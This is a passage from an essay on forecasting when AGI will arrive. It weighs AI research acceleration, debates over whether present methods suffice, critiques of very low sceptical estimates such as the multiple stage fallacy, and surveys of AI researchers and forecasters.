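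Even a little feedback can change the dates a lot. In the example above, 7.4 doublings at seven months each took 52 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they take 38 months. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. Real horizons can't become infinite, so something must eventually slow their growth, and the forecast depends heavily on what slows it and when.

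The December 2025 version gave such obstacles more weight. According to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki), it added limits on electricity, data-centre construction and chip supply, and its dates moved about four years later than the old model's. Its central estimates were May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, but the group has since moved them earlier.

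METR's eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic provides evidence that the feedback has started. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Human researchers were still in charge and used AI mainly as an assistant.

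Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The acceleration is harder to see from outside the company. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

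METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, and says he disagrees with the AI Futures Project's more aggressive view. Both estimates are far above 20 percent, even though they cover only one year.

### What might be missing

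In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that trends like these may not be leading to AGI. He thinks general intelligence probably depends on several deep ideas about how to learn and think, which evolution found through an enormous search. He thinks humans have found few of these ideas, and he sees no strong evidence that AI companies have the rest or are close to finding them.

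The achievements of language models don't persuade him. When an AI does something that seemed to need general intelligence, he thinks people conclude only that the AI is more general than expected, though they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than expected. He points out that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and that a person who knew everything a language model knows could do much more with it.

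Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI can speed up the work that AI companies already do. But he argues that if the missing ideas are ones most researchers never have, giving those researchers ten times as much free time won't produce ten times as many such ideas. He put the chance that current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4 percent, though obviously more than 0.1 percent.

Demski, who put the chance of AGI within about five years at around 60 percent, answered that AI companies have already changed their methods when the old ones ran into limits. Training on human text alone could at best reproduce what people write. In 2022 companies added training on human judgements of quality, and in 2024 they added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which can take models beyond what any person has written. Researchers don't need to foresee every remaining weakness, because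 they can fix one, see what fails next and try again. AI can also speed up research without having every human ability. On how much data AI needs, he cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which small models reached roughly the level of GPT-2 from about as much language as a child hears. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed, because GPT-2 is much weaker than current models.

Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that Demski's examples didn't settle the matter. Demski thinks the abilities essential to AGI are within reach of the systems and data that companies will soon have. Benson-Tilsen doubts this because people rarely write down the false starts and half-formed thoughts that lead to a discovery, so AI can't learn them from text.

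### Two paths to AGI

Their disagreement can be turned into a calculation. Let *s* be the chance that present methods suffice for AGI. "Present methods" here includes the kind of improvement that companies already make every year or two, but no fundamental new idea. If present methods suffice, suppose that they have a 50 percent chance of getting there within ten years, since that is when the inputs will probably grow fastest. If they don't suffice, someone has to find the missing ideas and build on them, and suppose that this has only a 1 percent chance of happening within ten years. The chance of AGI within ten years is then

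0.5 × *s* + 0.01 × (1 − *s*).

| Chance that present methods suffice (*s*) | AGI through present methods | AGI through new ideas | Total within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.95 percent | about 3.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 0.8 percent | about 11 percent |
| 40 percent | 20 percent | 0.6 percent | about 21 percent |

An estimate between 2 and 10 percent corresponds to an *s* between about 2 and 18 percent, and an estimate between 10 and 20 percent to an *s* between about 18 and 39 percent. Two people who agree about everything else in the calculation can therefore end up in different ranges because one is more sure than the other that something essential is missing.

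The 50 percent also affects the total. If it were 25 percent, a person with an *s* of 40 percent would get about 11 percent instead of 21. The 1 percent mainly affects sceptics' totals. Raising it to 3 percent increases the total from 3.5 to 5.4 percent when *s* is 5 percent, but only from 21 to 22 percent when *s* is 40 percent.

Benson-Tilsen's figure fits the lower range. If present methods would, assuming they suffice, have a 30 percent chance of reaching AGI by 2030, then "less than 4 percent" implies an *s* below about 13 percent and a ten-year estimate below about 7.5 percent. Demski's 60 percent doesn't fit the calculation, because the total cannot exceed 50 percent with these inputs. He must think both that present methods very probably suffice and that they will reach AGI quickly.

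Ben's 20 percent covers only five years, so he needs a higher *s* than the table suggests. Suppose the 1 percent for new ideas becomes 0.5 percent over five years. If present methods, assuming they suffice, have a 25 percent chance of producing AGI by the end of 2031, he needs an *s* of about 80 percent. If that chance is concentrated in the early years, as Todd argues, and comes to 40 percent by then, he needs an *s* of about 50 percent. Anna's 0.2 percent is below the 0.5 percent for new ideas, so doubts about present methods alone can't justify her estimate.

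### Evidence about whether present methods suffice

A good test is whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work that requires judgement. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, so AI could become superhuman at coding and mathematics but remain poor at deciding what is worth doing.

METR's latest results suggest that the gap is still large, even though its November 2026 update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone with a low *s* would predict these results, although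 a single round can't show whether the gap is closing.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's graph suggests, and that this gap is growing. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the software that runs finished models.

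But the same figures show rapid improvement. In March the agents had completed 23 percent of the shorter tasks and 13 percent of the longer ones. Fitting a curve like METR's to these four numbers gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of roughly five months. This estimate is very rough because it rests on so few numbers, and Naam finds much slower growth when the standard is 80 percent success. Still, it suggests that AI is several doublings behind METR's graph on real research but is also improving there. If the doubling time stayed at five months, being three doublings behind would delay a milestone by about fifteen months.

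Original work is harder to judge. During the 2025 debate Demski conceded that language models made basic mistakes when he asked them to prove new theorems. In September 2026 an OpenAI model produced the proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, so that weakness was not a permanent limit of present methods. Benson-Tilsen could reply that a computer can check a proof, and that inventing a new field of mathematics would be a better test. That is a reasonable reply, but it leaves the sceptic with a narrower claim than before about what these models cannot do.

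An *s* of 5 percent was a defensible guess in 2018, when no system could do a wide range of intellectual work. If AGI means a system that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, 5 percent is hard to defend now. It requires near certainty that the remaining weaknesses need a fundamental new idea, and several weaknesses that looked fundamental have since been overcome by more training or changes in training. The failures on judgement are a good reason not to be confident that *s* is close to 100 percent. A stricter definition lowers *s*, so someone who agrees with Hassabis that AGI must be able to produce a theory on the scale of Einstein's could still reasonably choose 10 or 20 percent, which gives about 6 or 11 percent for the next ten years.

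## Whether an estimate below 1 percent can be justified

Some well-informed people put the chance of AGI far below the lower of these ranges. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the most detailed argument for such a low estimate and puts the chance at 0.4 percent. Both writers were enthusiastic about AI. One directed AI products at a drug company, and the other was a research engineer at OpenAI who had placed well in several forecasting tournaments. They submitted the paper to an essay contest whose judges had put the chance at 10 to 45 percent.

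The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all valuable tasks, at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be working on a large scale by the deadline, in physical jobs as well as office jobs, for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten events that would all have to happen and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

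| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60 percent |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40 percent |
| Running it costs less than 25 dollars per hour of human-equivalent work | 16 percent |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60 percent |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46 percent |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past the deadline | 70 percent |
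| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay, for example by warning us to slow down | 90 percent |
| Wars don't | 70 percent |
| Pandemics don't | 90 percent |
| Severe depressions don't | 95 percent |

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to 1.1 percent and those of the last five to 38 percent, so the chance of all ten happening is 0.4 percent.

The lowest probability, 16 percent, comes from a comparison with the brain. The paper estimates that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. It forecasts that hardware will improve at most about 100-fold in fifteen years. AGI would then be cheap enough only if it needed at most roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation.

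A machine as intelligent as a person could advise governments and write well-cited papers and still fail this test if it cost too much to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think such a machine may well exist by 2043. One reader removed the steps on running costs, robots and mass production of chips from their estimate, kept their other numbers, and got 9 percent. That figure is for something closer to what Anna and Ben are arguing about, since Ben's wording requires only a public demonstration of AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would presumably give a lower figure for 2031 than for 2043, but their 0.4 percent is not an estimate of Ben's event at any date.

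### The multiple stage fallacy

Multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, as the authors admit. Theirs average about 58 percent, which doesn't sound pessimistic, but they would have to average 79 percent for the product to reach 10 percent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. By splitting an event into enough stages, a person can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

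The same arithmetic trick can also make AGI look almost certain. Suppose an optimist lists ten research programmes that might produce AGI, and gives each a 58 percent chance of failing even if all the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all ten fail is then 0.4 percent, which makes AGI 99.6 percent certain, and nobody should believe that estimate either.

Naming a fallacy doesn't show which number is wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss two mistakes that would justify the charge. One is to forget that success at one step makes the next more likely. Multiplying the probabilities is correct even when the steps are correlated, provided that each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If two steps each have a 40 percent chance overall, but the second has an 80 percent chance once the first has succeeded, the chance of both is 32 percent, not 16 percent.

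The authors reply that they did assume the earlier successes, and that their figure for chip production would otherwise have been much lower than 46 percent. Critics still found estimates that don't seem to reflect this assumption. Much of the risk from war, for example, comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. But if the world has already expanded chip production enormously, it probably depends less on Taiwan. One of the authors called this a great criticism and agreed that the estimate might be too close to present conditions. However, raising the war step to 90 percent and removing the risk of a depression altogether would bring the total to only 0.54 percent.

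The other mistake, leaving out alternative routes, matters more. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above their own averages. That chance is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, but the sum is above average half the time, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI can manage with cruder robots. The authors reply that their steps are general enough to cover many routes, and that they averaged over a very wide range of computing needs.

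Another critic pointed out that the list includes five events that could derail AGI but none that could speed it up. Suppose three events could speed it up: an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes the missing discoveries, and an economic boom that increases funding. If each has a 5 percent chance of producing AGI by the deadline when it would otherwise be late, the total rises from 0.4 to about 14 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, the total is a little over 3 percent. These chances are invented, and the critic conceded that a project decades behind schedule is hard to rescue. But one author accepted that including such events was very reasonable and would give a much higher estimate.

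One defender of the method said that it works quite well for businesses, which routinely predict sales by multiplying the shares of customers who get from each stage to the next. But businesses can count their customers at every stage, and nobody has comparable data for AGI, so small omissions are hard to notice and can multiply the estimate by ten. For an event as demanding as the one the paper defines, a few percent looks easier to defend than 0.4 percent.

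### Bouchard's 1 in 10,000

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, gives a much lower estimate without multiplying probabilities for a list of steps. The post puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, with a best guess that might be below 1 in 10,000. A note added later that month puts the chance by the end of 2034 at significantly less than 1 in 5,000. Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little experience, so a large collection of slowly learned skills doesn't count.

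AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft II at the level of top players, illustrates the difference. It began by imitating human games and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a professional who had played sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have only 23 years of practice, so the human learned more than 2,500 times faster. Bouchard gives five reasons why larger models and more data won't make up for this:

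- Training can't grow enough. Toby Ord calculated that one more leap in ability through reinforcement learning alone, of the size that separates successive GPT models, would take a million times as much computation and five years of the world's electricity.
- AI can't learn from video in the way that it learns from text, and researchers don't know how to fix this.
- For many skills the data doesn't exist. Hardly any recordings of psychotherapy or private business negotiations are available, for instance.
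- Most jobs keep changing, so a worker has to adapt after seeing very few examples.
- Language models generalise poorly. In trillions of words of output, they had not produced one correct new idea in any academic field.

Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so Bouchard also used comparisons. One was that John F. Kennedy is more likely to be secretly alive than AI is to surpass the best human minds by 2030. David Mathers, who thought the AI scenario had perhaps a 2 or 3 percent chance, found this incomprehensible, since Kennedy would be 108 and a crowd saw him shot. Mathers added that a panel of experts had given the scenario a median chance of 23 percent, which should shift anyone's estimate at least a little. Bouchard later read the survey and objected to the wording of the question.

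Another comparison was with Jill Stein, a minor-party candidate, winning the next US presidential election. Bouchard first put Stein's chance at about 0.1 percent, then worked it out more carefully as 0.02 percent and cut the AGI estimate by the same factor of five, openly acknowledging that nothing about AI had changed. This revision shows that the comparison conveys how unlikely AGI feels to the person making it, but does not measure its probability.

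### What has changed since

The claim that language models have no new ideas is out of date, because the proof on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 was correct and new. Bouchard also dismissed nearly all AI tests as evidence about AGI, except possibly the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are designed to require quick learning. In October 2025 the best systems solved less than 30 percent of the second version. GPT-6 Astra's much higher scores on the third version are hard to reconcile with the view that AI has made almost no progress in generalising, though they don't prove that AGI has arrived.

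Ord's calculation may well be right about reinforcement learning with the methods of 2025. Progress could still continue, because developers can also improve the methods, as Mathers pointed out at the time. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours between March and October 2026, and this did not require a million new data centres.

The older essay is also out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that AI had advanced rapidly only on a limited number of narrow tasks, which was debatable in 2023 and is plainly false now. Their figure for the brain implies that driving, if it uses 1 percent of a brain, takes at least 10¹⁸ operations a second, but a critic estimated that self-driving cars use about 10¹⁴. One of the essay's authors thought this an excellent argument, though the cars still handled unusual situations much worse than people do. The same author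 said that lowering the figure for the brain by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16 percent. That would bring the total to between 0.65 and 0.9 percent, so correcting this mistake alone would not lift it above 1 percent.

Much of the sceptics' case still holds. People learn most things from far fewer examples than AI needs. AI developers still lack recordings of therapy sessions, and METR's recent results show that models do poorly on work that requires judgement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected some thirty predictions about self-driving cars, going back to 1940, and most were too optimistic. A system that works in a demonstration can take many more years to become reliable. To do nearly all physical work cheaply, AI would also need factories, power stations and robots, which take years to build however capable the software is.

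But these are mainly reasons to doubt that present methods will be enough. Many specialists share that doubt, including 76 percent of the AI researchers in one survey, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 1 in 10,000, because someone might find a better method. Bouchard says that the solution to learning from video isn't known to be more than seven years away, and that "we have no idea when it will be solved". Someone who has no idea when a problem will be solved can't be 99.99 percent sure that it won't be solved by 2032.

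One possible answer is that several problems must all be solved in time. If there are four, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being solved, the chance of solving all four is 1 in 10,000. But learning from little data, generalising and adapting to change look like three sides of the same problem, so treating them as independent repeats the multiple stage fallacy on a smaller scale. If one discovery could solve all three, only two independent steps would remain, and the chance would be 1 in 100.

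One commenter noted how fast a new method can develop. In 2018 large language models were the subject of a paper or two, and seven years later they could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Bouchard replied that they still weren't AGI, so the example shows only that seven years is enough for a lot of progress. That is correct, but justifying an estimate of 1 in 10,000 requires showing that seven years is almost certainly not enough to reach AGI.

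### If the argument itself is wrong

Suppose that a sceptic's argument looks sound, and that if it is sound, the chance of AGI is tiny. The sceptic might still have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for disasters such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. When experts calculate the probability of an event *X*, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument *A* is sound. The probability that the rest of us need is

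P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the total chance is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

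Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts judging dangerous experiments, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, although no human argument is nearly reliable enough to support such a figure.

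Now suppose that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's argument has a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong, and that if it is, transformative AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2043. The total is

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.36 percent.

The next table varies both assumptions.

| Chance that the argument is badly wrong | AGI then has a 2 percent chance | AGI then has a 10 percent chance | AGI then has a 20 percent chance |
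|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.9 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.6 percent | 1.4 percent | 2.4 percent |
| 25 percent | 0.8 percent | 2.8 percent | 5.3 percent |

The correction raises the estimate because almost any other figure is higher than 0.4 percent. It likewise lowers an estimate of 99 percent, and it barely affects estimates in the middle.

One of the authors objected to putting error bars on the 0.4 percent because the number already reflects their uncertainty. It does reflect their uncertainty about each step, but the list of steps might be wrong. Ord and colleagues observe that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed. If the 0.4 percent is meant to include that possibility, the authors must think the list is very unlikely to be wrong. A total of 0.4 percent allows at most a 4 percent chance that the list is wrong if AGI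 has a 10 percent chance in those cases, even if AGI is impossible whenever the list is right. The authors would then need to be at least 96 percent confident in the list, which is a lot for a new method applied to an unprecedented event.

### Telepathy, UFOs and AGI

A sceptic in the discussion of Chappell's argument complained that people make the same appeal to humility for UFOs and telepathy. Plenty of clever people believe in such things and have spent years studying them. Hinduism has 1.2 billion followers, including far more scientists and philosophers than expect AGI soon. If "you might be wrong, and clever people disagree" is enough to raise the probability of near-term AGI above 1 percent, it seems it should do the same for these other beliefs.

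Mathers answered that near-term AGI, unlike telepathy and crystal healing, doesn't conflict with known physics. He also repeated his point about the serious companies and investors behind AGI, but admitted that it is hard to tell how much deference a group of experts deserves when their claims fall between textbook science and the plainly supernatural.

The formula makes his answer more exact. If the case against telepathy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and telepathy would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real even then, the possibility of a mistake adds one in a million to the estimate, and telepathy is still ruled out by any ordinary cutoff. The correction is large only when the argument could easily fail and the event would be fairly likely if it did. Both are true of AGI, because the case against it rests on predictions about research, which often fail, and companies are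 ready to spend heavily to build it if they do.

The appeal to serious organisations is weaker than the appeal to physics, because AGI breaks no known law whether or not anyone invests in it. Fergusq replied that the companies have a strong incentive to say AGI is close, since some might go bankrupt if investors stopped believing it, and that many of these investors don't understand the technology. Mathers thought that few people would invest large sums in a 1 in 1,000 chance. But investors can profit from AI that falls far short of AGI, so their investment shows only that they expect AI to be useful.

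### What 1 in 10,000 would need

If a sceptic's argument makes AGI by 2032 impossible when it is sound, and leaves a 10 percent chance when it isn't, a credence of 1 in 10,000 requires the argument to be sound 999 times out of 1,000. Published science may not be that reliable, and forecasts of technology certainly aren't. A long history of failure doesn't do much to justify such a low estimate either. In Davidson's simplest model, a 1 in 10,000 chance over the seven years from 2026 to 2032 implies that AGI had a chance of about 1 in 70,000 in the first year of research. The lowest first-year chance that Davidson thought defensible was 1 in 3,000.

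Several independent arguments could justify an estimate below 1 percent, even though a single one can't. If Bouchard's five reasons were independent and each was enough to rule out AGI by itself, each could have a 16 percent chance of being wrong, and the chance of all five being wrong would still be only about 1 in 10,000. But four of the five depend on AI continuing to learn in roughly the way it does now, so a better way of learning could defeat all four at once. The fifth, about the cost of further training, would probably fail too, because a system that learns from less experience also needs less computation. A sceptic who wants to defend an estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore has to find obstacles that would each need a different solution.

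An estimate below 1 percent is easiest to defend when something slow and measurable must happen first. If AGI is defined as doing nearly all the world's work, including physical work, nobody could build enough robots by the end of 2027, and a forecaster can reasonably put the chance below 1 in 10,000 without settling any question about intelligence. A definition that requires only a software demonstration has no such bottleneck. We can still ask today whether the support for a forecast of 1 in 10,000 is strong enough, even though waiting until 2032 and seeing no AGI could not refute it.

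Anna's estimate of 0.2 percent by the end of 2031 requires less confidence. If her argument would rule out AGI by then if sound, but leave a 5 percent chance if it failed, she must be 96 percent sure that it is sound. If its failure would leave Ben's 20 percent, she must be 99 percent sure. There may be an argument that strong against a machine that could have come up with general relativity, but none of the arguments here is nearly that strong against one that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, because models have recently overcome too many of the limits those arguments relied on.

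## Using surveys, forecasters and their track record

Anna and Ben could also look at the many probabilities that AI researchers and professional forecasters have given for AGI, or for something close to it. Anna can hardly be 99 percent sure of her argument without knowing how many informed people reject it.

### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and its *FAQ* explains the method. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to answer, and the group paid respondents. When it checked who hadn't replied, it found that people who did their first degree in Asia were a little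 less likely to reply and expected advanced AI sooner, so a representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

The main question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) is when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents give the chance of this by fixed years, and others give the years by which the chance reaches fixed levels. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, combines the answers into a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, if science continues undisrupted. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, puts the 25 percent date at about 2032.

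The researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not post the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The 50 percent date was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The expected wait until that date therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

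If the whole curve shrank in the same proportion as the median between 2023 and 2024, the 10 percent date would still be about the end of 2027 and the 25 percent date would be around 2031. On that assumption, a typical sample of published researchers gave about a one in four chance that an event more demanding than Ben's would happen by his deadline. The researchers answered two years ago, when o1 was among the newest models. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

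### Wording that moves the date by decades

The same survey asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. In 2023 the answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116, 69 years after the 50 percent date for every task. In the latest round the 50 percent date for occupations was 2098, still 56 years after the one for tasks.

This makes little sense, because if a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it can also do every job. By any given date, automating all occupations should be at least as likely as automating all tasks. AI Impacts assigns different versions of its questions at random, so differences between respondents probably don't explain the gap. The survey team doesn't know why it is so large. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may be imagining jobs like the priesthood, which people would keep even if machines did them better,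 or may simply not be thinking carefully.

The wording also affects near-term forecasts. With the tasks wording, the 2023 answers imply a chance of a little under 25 percent by the end of 2031. With the occupations wording, they imply about 6 percent, if the 10 percent chance by 2037 builds up evenly. Someone with a cutoff of 10 percent would therefore rule the event out under the occupations wording but not under the tasks wording. Both figures are far above Anna's 0.2 percent.

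Turning thousands of answers into one curve also involves choices. An analyst has to fit a continuous distribution to the three points that each respondent gives, and then combine the distributions (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Adamczewski recommends summarising the result as a range, from a 20 percent chance by 2048 to an 80 percent chance by 2103, instead of as a median. The range shows how little the researchers agree, but it starts at 2048, so a reader who wants to know about 2031 needs a lower percentile.

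Wording can also affect estimates of very small probabilities. In one experiment, people read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of human extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this only once, and that someone whose real guess was 0.0001 percent would be more likely to write 0 or 1 percent than 5. The experiment was about extinction, so the effect may not carry over to AGI. If it does, percentages may lead people to overstate tiny chances, but comparisons with very unlikely events, like Bouchard's, may also make estimates artificially low.

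### Surveys that count heads

Sceptics most often cite a figure from a 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question didn't specify a time frame, and "unlikely" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 40 percent chance.

A large majority of a group can doubt that present methods will work while the group's average estimate still implies a substantial chance of near-term AGI. Suppose the doubtful 76 percent would put *s*, the chance that present methods suffice, at 15 percent on average, and the other 24 percent would put it at 70 percent. The average is then 28 percent, which in the earlier calculation gives AGI about a 15 percent chance within ten years. Some of the 76 percent may also have had in mind a narrower range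 of methods than the calculation covers.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a much smaller survey of 103 researchers, which the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. In the survey, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3 percent said AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9 percent thought it impossible.

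That makes 66 percent who think AGI is here or at most five years away. Yet 52.4 percent said that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18 percent of the sample must have given both answers, so doubting present methods does not always mean expecting a long wait. These researchers either expect the breakthrough very soon or gave inconsistent answers.

These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If 24 percent of researchers name the next two years as their best guess, the average probability that all the researchers give to those years could be well above or below 24 percent, depending on how sure that group is and how much probability the others give to the same years.

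### What forecasters expect

Publishing papers on AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it. In 2022, researchers expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions, but few of them know much about AI.

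In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and subject experts debated catastrophic risks, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048, using the harder Metaculus question's definition. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about 1.1 percent a year, or 5 percent over five years. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and 80,000 Hours notes that some of their forecasts about computing power have already proved wrong. The tournament is now mainly useful as a record of what careful outsiders believed in 2022. A year later, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28 percent chance of AGI by 2030.

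In February 2026, nearly 2,000 Metaculus forecasts on the same question averaged a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. The median has since moved to November 2030. Taken at face value, that means a better than even chance by the end of 2031, even though the question includes a robotics test.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly questions computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round from April and May 2026. AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical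 tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote gives a different test, beating the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. People often quote the 2050 date without this condition. The unconditional chance by 2039 is about 20 percent (80 percent times 25 percent), and the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. If the 20 percent builds up evenly from May 2026, the chance by the end of 2031 is about 9 percent. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

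The table puts the near-term figures side by side. The events differ, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean more optimism about AI.

| Who | When | Event | Chance by an early date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10 percent by 2027 |
| Same survey, other wording | October 2023 | Every occupation is automatable | 10 percent by 2037 |
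| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | Metaculus's harder test | 25 percent by 2048 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | AGI | about 28 percent by 2030 |
| Metaculus | second half of 2026 | Metaculus's harder test | 50 percent by November 2030 |
| LEAP experts | spring 2026 | 90th-percentile professional work | about 20 percent by 2039 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | early 2026, since moved earlier | Top-expert level at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27 percent by 2028 |

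Forecasts have moved both earlier and later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two precise forecasts for roughly the same event, when AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most of them moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, including Kokotajlo, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus community, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved earlier. The author remarks that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move next. If they expect to choose an earlier date in six months, they should already be forecasting an earlier date now.

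### The 23 percent that wasn't a probability

One LEAP figure caused an argument that is relevant to anyone quoting a survey. In 2025 the panel read three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent. Mathers cited the 23 percent figure to dispute Bouchard's comparison with John F. Kennedy.

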